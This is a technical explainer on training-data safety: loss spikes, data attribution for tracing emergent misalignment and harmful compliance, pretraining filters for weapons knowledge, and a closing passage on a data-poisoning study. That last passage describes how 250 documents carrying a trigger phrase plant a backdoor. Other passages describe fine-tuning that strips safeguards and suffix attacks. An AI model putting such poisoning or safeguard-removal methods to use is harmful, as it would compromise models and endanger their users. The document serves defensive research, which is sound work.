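Running each test up to three times raises this to about 98%, but requires up to 27 replays. Skipping the whole window makes more sense for a team that mainly wants to recover its run.

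### Repeated text as a cause

Engineers who inspected suspect batches have often found repetition. The team behind OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, found many long stretches of repeated n-grams (short sequences of tokens) in batches where spikes occurred. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of training to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated across the whole context. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes a tool for such inspections, which extracts the batch for a given step number.

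Repeated sequences do not reliably cause spikes, however. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data, or in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. The same sequence also appeared in batches without spikes. The team removed every document with 32 or more consecutive repeats of an n-gram of 1 to 13 tokens, and had the training software ignore any such sequences that remained. This made spikes in the gradient norm clearly rarer but did not eliminate them, and it did not affect the norm's slow growth over the run.

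In the K2-Horizon runs, two pairs of models trained on identical batches in the same order. On the path that led to the final model, the 7B model had 403 spikes and the 32B model had 100. In the other pair, the 3.7B model had 225 and the 36B model had 30. The data can't account for these differences because it was the same. The models differ in size, learning rate and partly in design, and the comparison can't show which of these matters.

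### The optimiser, the arithmetic and the architecture

Spikes can occur without any bad data. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and most large runs use a version of one called Adam. Leaving out small corrections, it works like this:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

The gradient is $g_t$, the parameter is $\theta_t$ and the learning rate is $\eta$. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of recent gradients and another, $v_t$, of their squares. A higher $\beta_2$ makes $v_t$ change more slowly.

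Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran this rule on the function $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which has one parameter and no training data at all. As $\theta$ approached the minimum, the gradients became tiny and $v_t$ decayed by about 1% per step. The effective step size $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ therefore kept growing. With the usual averaging of gradients ($\beta_1 = 0.9$), the updates become unstable when

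$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_t}} > \frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{1-\beta_1} = 38.$$

Past that point each step overshot the minimum by more than the last. The loss started to rise at step 782 and kept rising until step 845, when larger gradients had pushed $v_t$ back up. Bai and colleagues found the same mechanism in small neural networks. They also cite a 2023 study by Molybog and colleagues, in which gradients and $v_t$ in a model's early layers decayed to nearly zero and then spiked when a large gradient arrived. That would fit the PaLM result, since the batch with the large gradient would do damage only once the optimiser had reached this state.

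Very large gradients are common. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found individual gradient values up to 1,000 times their typical size in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They were less frequent on a cleaner dataset but did not disappear. Setting them to zero improved a 60-million-parameter model, so they were harmful. In a simulation, one such gradient distorted Adam's running average of the gradient ($m_t$) for about 50 steps and its running average of the squared gradient ($v_t$) for more than 200, so a batch can affect updates long after it was processed.

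Chen and colleagues provoked spikes in small models by raising the learning rate, and examined the worst single prediction during one spike. The text was an ordinary phrase in which "Command" should continue as "Commandery". The model assigned almost all the probability to "ible" as the next token, and its loss on the correct token was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. When they skipped the batches with the highest losses and restored an earlier optimiser state, new spikes soon followed. Adding trainable scale factors to the normalisation layers, which keep the model's internal values moderate in size, removed the sudden spikes in all five pairs of runs they compared.

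Chen and colleagues also studied slower failures, in which the loss rises late in a long run and never recovers. These came from rounding in the last layer, where Adam gradually shifts the scores of all tokens together. In exact arithmetic this shift would have no effect, but as the scores grow larger, less precision is left for the differences between them. Runs with 16-bit arithmetic in that layer eventually failed, while runs with 32-bit arithmetic stayed stable. They caution that their results may not carry over to large models at normal learning rates.

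Changes to the architecture can have just as large an effect. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), models without a final normalisation layer had between 5 and 11 spikes in their first 25,000 steps, while those with one had none. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model that spiked under several shuffles of its data. Moving the normalisation and lowering $\beta_2$ stabilised it. Which mechanism dominates in the largest runs is still an open problem (*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, 2026). An engineer has to rule out a defective processor before blaming any of these causes.

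### Whether to skip data or change the model

Open training runs in 2026 combine a stable design with automatic skipping. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes software that skips five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeds 5, which happened twice in the run, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. Recent Olmo models also skip updates with an abnormally high gradient norm, and *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that this happens very rarely. The Ling team put the data from skipped updates back into later batches at random. This avoids losing the data and also roughly tests it, because data that later causes no trouble was probably not bad in itself.

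The 375B K2-Horizon run relied more on rollbacks. A monitor read the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and one of them exceeded 1.2. The team set no limit on restarts from the same checkpoint, so that a repeated failure would draw an engineer's attention. The run needed 40 rollbacks to checkpoints older than the latest one. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

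The strongest case for changing the design comes from Marin, an open project that was training a 32-billion-parameter model. The loss spiked often but recovered quickly each time, and trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had been smooth. The team tightened the limits on the gradient and skipped outliers, with little effect. After a later spike, the loss did not return to its old level. Skipping the step that caused the spike didn't help, and switching to the Muon optimiser looked promising at first but also failed.

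The team finally added QK-Norm mid-run. A language model computes how relevant each earlier token is by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys, and QK-Norm rescales these lists first so that the comparison scores can't become extreme. The changed model caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens, and the spikes ended. The team also restarted the learning rate from a low value, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of QK-Norm, but the earlier fixes had all failed on the same model.

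QK-Norm doesn't prevent every spike. Chen and colleagues saw spikes even though all their models had it. *Olmo 3* lists QK-Norm, a penalty on large output scores and a limit on the gradient norm, yet *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that spikes in Olmo 3's gradient norm became more frequent as training went on. Spikes stayed infrequent in a model with a partly different architecture.

Skipping the suspect batches makes sense for one or two isolated spikes, because it loses only a few updates and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. If spikes keep returning after those batches are removed, the data is probably not the main problem, and more skipping only delays a change to the optimiser or the architecture. Marin took 6.5 billion tokens to catch up, a small setback compared with K2-Horizon's deepest rollback, although the two models differ too much for an exact comparison.

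A batch can destabilise a run without being a source of unsafe behaviour. For example, a page filled with one repeated token can disrupt optimisation, but it contains no dangerous instructions. A smooth loss curve doesn't show that the data is safe either, because harmful text can be as easy to predict as any other. Even a large change in ability may not show on the curve. Partway through a later training stage, the 3.7B K2-Horizon model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell by about 28 percentage points and recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated, without a loss spike.

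## Tracing unsafe behaviour back to training examples

Suppose a team fine-tunes an assistant on 100,000 conversations. Training goes smoothly, but the assistant starts recommending dangerous doses of medicine. The team already has prompts that trigger this behaviour, and now wants to find the conversations that caused it and remove or correct them.

Data attribution methods use the model that the team already has to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Measuring this directly would mean leaving out one conversation, training again and checking whether the behaviour weakens. That would take 100,000 training runs, one for each conversation, and most would show no change because a single example rarely makes a measurable difference. Data attribution suits the stages that train on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the fault may lie in the reward, and OpenAI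 has traced a model's verbal habit to a reward.

### Influence functions

The classical estimate, the influence function, comes from statistics. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write it as

$$\mathcal{I}(z,\phi) = -\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $z$ is one training example and $\hat\theta$ denotes the trained model's parameters. The function $\phi$ measures the behaviour, for instance as the log-probability of a particular harmful reply, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\phi$ gives the direction of parameter change that strengthens the behaviour fastest. $\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$ is the loss on the example. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how fast that loss's gradient changes as the parameters change.

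The formula can be derived by considering the end of an ideal training run, where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Increasing the weight of $z$ by a small $\epsilon$ adds a pull of $-\epsilon\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$, and the parameters shift by $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)$ before the other examples balance it. Multiplying this shift by $\nabla_\theta\,\phi$ gives the change in the behaviour, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the score. A positive score means that more weight on $z$ would strengthen the behaviour.

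$H$ is hard to store and invert because it has one row and one column for every parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, or about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its number of rows. Researchers therefore use approximations. The most common one for language models, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. Even so, Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a large model before it reaches one.

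### Cheaper scores

Gradient similarity compares the two gradients directly, without the Hessian. An example gets a high score if training on it would push the parameters in the same direction as training on the harmful reply. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) saved more time by computing gradients only in the last four blocks of the model and compressing them heavily. Processing 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs.

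A toy model with two parameters shows how the scores differ. Suppose training on the harmful reply would push the parameters by (3, 4). The team compares this push with those from three training examples. For the last column, the Hessian has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse divides the first number by 16 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Training example | Push | Dot product | Cosine | Influence function |
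|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, overconfident bad advice | (1, 1) | 7 | 0.99 | 4.2 |
| One-word trivia answer | (8, 0) | 24 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Careful refusal | (0, −2) | −8 | −0.80 | −8 |

For the bad advice, the dot product is $3\times1+4\times1=7$. The cosine divides this by the lengths of both pushes, which gives $7/(5\times\sqrt2)\approx0.99$. The influence function gives $3\times1/16+4\times1\approx4.2$.

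The dot product ranks the trivia answer first only because its gradient is so large. This happens with real models too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that short replies tend to have larger gradients, because an example's gradient is an average over its tokens. The cosine ignores the gradient's size and ranks the bad advice first. The influence function gives the same order because the loss curves steeply along the first parameter, so the other examples would undo most of the change from the trivia answer.

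Representation-based scores use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. A layer has thousands of activations per token, while the model has billions of parameters. RepT, a method from Li and colleagues, takes the activations at the last token of the prompt and appends a gradient showing how the activations at the first token of the reply would have to change to make that reply more likely. It builds this combined vector for the harmful reply and for every training example, then ranks the examples by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the harmful reply's.

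The cheapest scores use a probe, a direction $v$ in the space of activations that separates, say, harmful replies from harmless ones. One version is

$$v^{\top}\,[\,a(x,y)-a(x,y')\,]$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the average activation for the training reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the reply that the model currently gives. The score is high if the training reply lies further in the harmful direction than what the model would have written anyway. Kowal and colleagues derived this from an influence function for concepts by replacing the Hessian, and then a second matrix, with the identity. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, and 57 seconds without the $y'$ term. But the shortest version sometimes failed entirely when the training data was flawed maths solutions and the behaviour was a generally "evil" manner, which have little in common on the surface.

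### Emergent misalignment

Many recent studies test attribution on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning a model on insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), their model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The code therefore can't be the whole cause, and an attribution method based only on the code would miss the difference between the two datasets.

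*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusal. A model with weakened refusal helps people who ask for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may give harmful advice to someone who asked an innocent question. Measured rates vary considerably with the judge and the cut-off, so percentages from different studies aren't comparable.

Researchers disagree about why the damage spreads. One explanation is that competent but bad examples are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and the model then writes like that author everywhere. Consistent with this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of persona-related directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero in a 14-billion-parameter model.

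Insecure code and malicious life advice share hardly any words, so searching the training data for similar text would not connect them. Reddy and colleagues tested whether comparing gradients would. They took two models fine-tuned on insecure code, collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. In the Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the scores would be of little use for picking out individual examples.

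### Finding planted examples

An attribution method is easiest to evaluate when the researcher already knows which training examples caused the behaviour. Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 everyday ones and fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model then gave harmful replies to at least 99% of 1,000 new harmful prompts, compared with between 0.5% and 11.4% when trained on the clean data alone. The planted examples, as a group, clearly caused the behaviour.

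They then ranked all the training examples for each harmful reply. Of the 250 that RepT ranked highest, 97% to 99% were planted, depending on the model. The figure was 24% to 29% for LESS, the best gradient method, and 10% to 23% for influence functions. Random selection would have given 5%. On one model, RepT took 22 minutes and influence functions took 20 hours.

The result is impressive, but the task was easy. The planted examples all came from one collection of harmful requests and the rest were ordinary tasks, so a simple text classifier might have separated them just as well. Li and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared RepT only with other attribution methods. High precision also doesn't show that the top-ranked examples did more to cause the behaviour than other planted ones, or that the ranking would work on data without planted examples.

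### Retraining without the suspects

An attribution score predicts what would happen if an example had counted for more or less in training. The decisive test is therefore to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain from the same starting point and measure the failure rate. If the method has only found text that resembles the harmful reply, the behaviour will persist. The test also needs repeats with different random seeds and a control run with the same number of examples removed at random, because training on less data can itself change a model.

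In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues ran this test at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions ten times each. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and they counted scores below 3 as misaligned. They trained 12 models for each filter.

| What they removed | Misaligned answers |
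|---|---|
| Nothing | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Every example in the dataset was bad advice, but some did much more damage than others. Filtering does not solve the problem, since a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is still useless as an adviser. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set, so a developer who finds such a dataset in the training mix would have to remove nearly all of it.

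Paulo and colleagues also filtered with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. On the all-bad dataset, removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference. When they mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard shifted the misalignment rate about as well as attribution did. A harmfulness score therefore works for separating openly bad examples from good ones, while attribution helps to rank the bad ones. Using the Hessian added little here, because EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosines.

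The most influential advice tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, although both correlations were moderate. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, found a similar pattern in single tokens. They scored each token in the training replies by how much fine-tuning had raised its likelihood, then fine-tuned again, excluding the high-scoring tokens from the loss. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. Excluding the same number of random tokens changed nothing. In the Llama model, the high-scoring tokens were associated more with confident phrasing than with medical vocabulary.

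Some attributions fail such a test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced persona-related features to web documents, converted the top documents into prompts and replies that kept their content and tone, and fine-tuned models on them. This produced no coherent emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on new prompts and replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents did. The documents' content was therefore not enough, and something about model-written text seems to matter too.

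Reading the top-ranked examples is a poor substitute for retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data and found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. An engineer reading the top ten may see nothing wrong with them, and may be tempted to invent a reason for each.

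The compute needed for retraining depends on the training stage. The 12 runs per filter at EleutherAI took little compute because each one passed once over a few thousand examples and trained only a small add-on to the model. It would be impractical to repeat a pretraining run of several months 12 times to test one suspicion about a website. The usual alternative would be to retrain a smaller model, which helps only if the two models learn the same thing from the same examples.

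### Contamination that nobody planted

The best-documented naturally occurring case comes from OLMo 2. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the model before and after preference tuning. They grouped test prompts and training examples by the similarity of their activation changes and read through the groups. Most groups reflected harmless changes, such as more use of bold type, but one contained harmful requests that the tuned model had started to answer.

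The trigger was a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", at the end of a harmful request. Before preference tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied with harmful requests, with or without such an instruction. After tuning, it complied in 7.63% of runs with the instruction and still rarely without it. The 32-billion-parameter version complied about 25% of the time. A tester who sent only the bare requests would have missed this behaviour. Some of the published examples are mild, such as an insult in mock-medieval English, so the percentages are better evidence of a gap in the safeguards than of serious danger.

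The cause was a subset of the 378,341 preference pairs, in which the higher-graded reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Twenty models had written the replies, and GPT-4o had graded them. Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from 150 prompts that showed the behaviour and used it to rank all the pairs. In separate experiments, they removed the top-ranked pairs or switched them so that the refusal became the preferred reply, then repeated the preference tuning. The table gives the share of harmful replies afterwards, over 120 prompts with 100 replies each.

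| Ranking method | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Switched 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

All three rankings beat random removal at every size, which is good evidence that they identify real causes. Their order is less certain, because a difference of one percentage point may be luck. Random removal alone gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, and the published error margins reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs.

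The results overstate the benefit of choosing which pairs to switch, since even switching random pairs reduced the rate to 4.96%. This is possibly because wrong labels weaken preference tuning as a whole and the model rarely complied before that stage. Switching 30,000 pairs also lowered the score on a school maths test from 72.5% to between 68% and 69.4%, depending on the ranking used.

Ranking the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language model as the judge. Testing the rankings cost more, because it took 24 rounds of preference tuning to cover every combination of four rankings, three sizes and two kinds of change. For that reason, Xiao and Aranguri examined only one behaviour in depth. Their study was possible only because OLMo's developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

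Natural contamination is harder to find than planted examples, partly because there are no correct labels to check against. No one knows how many of the 378,341 pairs were faulty, so no one can calculate precision, and the 30,000 pairs the probe selected probably include many harmless ones. A method's score on planted data is also a weak guide to its performance on natural data. LESS found only about a quarter of the examples that Li and colleagues had planted, yet an adapted version of it supplied the gradient ranking for OLMo 2, where removing 3,000 pairs halved the harmful replies.

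Training data that weakens a model's safeguards but looks harmless is harder still to detect. Reddy and colleagues scored the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to known unsafe replies, and removed the 20% that scored highest. They trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with an automated method that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack's success rate dropped from 47.7% to 37% on a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% on a Llama model and from 48% to 41% on an Olmo model. Removing the 20% that a language model rated least safe instead made almost no difference.

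The discarded examples included many Python error messages and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that they haven't shown this. They could test it by removing only the error messages and retraining. Whatever the explanation, a researcher planting harmful examples for a benchmark would never think to plant these.

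### Using one model's scores on another

Computing scores with a small model would take much less compute, but the scores don't transfer fully to other models. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores from 11 models of the Olmo, Qwen and Llama families. When they fine-tuned the same model again with a different seed, the rankings of the examples correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores still changed Olmo's misalignment rate, but usually by less than filtering with Olmo's own scores. Correlations were not clearly higher between models from the same family.

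Reddy and colleagues got better results. They computed all their Tulu 3 scores on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the data filtered with those scores made larger models from all three families harder to attack. The two results are compatible. Removing a fifth of a large mixed dataset requires only a rough ranking, and models may agree on that even if they rank individual pieces of bad career advice differently. Reddy and colleagues also didn't report how much more each model would have gained from its own scores. A team can reasonably use a small model to narrow a million examples down to a suspicious fraction, but it should score that fraction again on the model that misbehaves before attributing the behaviour to particular examples.

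## Filtering training data before it is used

A data filter is a rule or classifier that removes examples before training. Unlike data attribution, which starts after a model has misbehaved, filtering requires developers to decide in advance what kinds of text could make a model unsafe, and then find that text among perhaps a billion documents.

### The stages of a filter

Checking a billion documents with human reviewers, or even with a large model, is too expensive, so it makes sense to filter in stages, starting with the cheapest.

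Deduplication is a good first stage because it leaves fewer documents for later stages to process. As a further reason to deduplicate, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites a lower risk that the model memorises text. Beam's developers also removed personal data and "not safe for work" content, and plan to add filters for individual harms.

The next filter can be a word list, which is fast and lets an engineer see exactly why it flagged a document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 6,178 terms to find text related to biological weapons. A language model extracted candidate terms from 15,231 specialist papers and checked each term for relevance. The software flagged any document with at least two of the terms. In a test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but it also flagged many harmless ones because it ignores context.

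A small classifier takes context into account when it scores each document, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. A larger model may be more accurate but takes far more compute per document, so developers can run it only on documents that an earlier stage has flagged. Finally, people read samples of the removed and the kept documents to measure the errors.

### When harmful documents are rare

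A filter's recall is the share of harmful documents that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a billion documents is harmful, and that a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It removes 95,000 harmful documents and misses 5,000. It also removes about 10 million clean ones, so only about one in 106 of the removed documents is harmful.

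The table shows what happens if a more expensive model, also with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as clean. The last row uses a lower threshold in the first stage, which raises that stage's recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 5%.

| Filter | Harmful removed | Harmful missed | Clean removed | Checked by the costlier model |
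|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 95,000 | 5,000 | 10 million | None |
| Two stages | 90,250 | 9,750 | 100,000 | 10.1 million |
| Two stages, lower first threshold | 94,050 | 5,950 | 500,000 | 50.1 million |

The second stage restores 99% of the clean documents that the first stage flagged, but it also wrongly restores some harmful ones and can't catch anything the first stage missed. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold for flagging. These figures assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the clean documents that reach the second stage are the ones that are hard to tell from harmful documents, such as virology lectures, so its false positive rate would probably be higher than 1%.

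The Deep Ignorance word list shows the same problem in practice. In the test set, 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, but more than a third of all documents in that set were relevant. In the pretraining data, the list flagged 8.42% of documents. The team then had a classifier check these and rejected only those it rated more likely relevant than not, which came to 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier was about right, roughly nine in ten of the flagged documents were harmless.

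Even when filtering removes only 1% of a corpus, the losses fall mostly on subjects close to the dangerous one, such as medicine. These losses may also matter more as training budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filters for quality rather than safety, found that with enough compute, not filtering at all can work best.

Having people review random samples is a good way to measure false positives, since a few hundred removed documents are enough to estimate how many were clean, but it is nearly useless for measuring misses. After the first stage in the example, about one in 198,000 of the kept documents is harmful, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have only a 5% chance of finding one. If she found none, the 3/n rule would put the rate below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow for nearly 300,000 missed documents, three times as many as the original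 corpus contained. A better check is to plant known harmful documents in the corpus and count how many the filter misses, although the result holds only for documents like the planted ones.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They replaced the documents they removed so that every model trained on the same amount of text. They then tested the models on a public benchmark of biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Some questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, so the team left out those that three other models could answer without seeing the question.

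The table's second column refers to the final 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more scientific text. In the completion test, the model scores each possible answer separately instead of choosing from a list. Guessing would give 25% on both weapons-related tests.

| Filter | Late-stage documents removed | Weapons-related, multiple choice | Weapons-related, completion | General ability |
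|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 5.0% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Adding the classifier roughly halved the number of late-stage documents removed, with little effect on the weapons-related scores. Each row describes a single model, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Even the two-stage version of the filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

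Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train the safeguards away. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models still substantially resisted it after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

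The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the missing knowledge, so an agent with a search tool could probably get around the filter. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using such a passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six classification methods using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they ran the small model on all of it and tried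 Sonnet as a second stage.

The small model alone reduced accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of what the unfiltered model knew beyond chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} \approx 33\%$$

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. But with Sonnet as the second stage, the model did slightly better on the weapons questions than with no filter. This is probably because the classifiers were compared on documents written by language models, which differ from real web pages. A second stage that wrongly restores too many harmful documents undoes the first stage's filtering, and this can happen even when it scores well on artificial test documents. People who checked samples of the flagged text found that it matched what the team wanted to remove, but that check couldn't reveal what the filter had missed.

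### Filtering single tokens

A dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise useful document, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and aims to preserve related knowledge, such as biology. In one version, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. The other version, which worked better, also hides those tokens from the model by replacing them with a placeholder.

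Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but 1.8 billion parameters is still small. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

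They also flipped some of the labels to test how much classification errors matter, and even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removes almost all medical text can compensate if the model is large enough to learn other subjects from what remains, but it also makes the model somewhat worse at those subjects.

Large developers could run these experiments on far bigger models, but they publish little about their filters. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about this. OpenAI did say that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of the open-weight model it released that year.

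### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model must recognise harmful requests to refuse them, and it learns to recognise them partly from harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise facts because these come from few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request.

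Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. It probably only had to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than detecting whether a familiar word is being used to hurt someone. But the method needs care, because the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

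Image generators can produce unsafe output without training on unsafe examples. In one set of runs in *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained without any images that the filter considered unsafe had an unsafe output rate of 16.6%. Fine-tuning it afterwards on safe images alone raised the rate to 25.3%. A developer who filters pretraining data therefore has to test the model again after every later stage.

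### Screening fine-tuning data with persona vectors

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to screen with the model itself. Persona vectors, proposed in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as malice or flattery. To find one, a developer instructs the model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtracts the average activations in the second case from those in the first.

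Before any training, the developer can calculate the same probe score that is used in data attribution. A high score suggests that training on the example would push the model towards the trait the probe measures, even if the text looks harmless to a reader. The score compares each training reply with the model's own, so the model has to answer every prompt, which would be far too slow for a pretraining corpus. The developer also has to think of the trait beforehand.

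*DataShield* (2026) provides evidence for screening with activations in general, but not for persona vectors. It tested several screening methods on 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, and removed the 20% that each method ranked as most damaging to safety. Methods based on internal representations protected the model's safeguards better than the others did. Results varied considerably between models. Fine-tuning on the full Alpaca data severely weakened the safeguards of Qwen2.5 but had no obvious effect on those of Llama 3, so a dataset that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

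### When 250 documents are enough

A few thousand documents that a filter misses can compromise a model if an attacker wrote them, even when they make up a tiny share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

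Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Using 100 poisoned documents was not enough.

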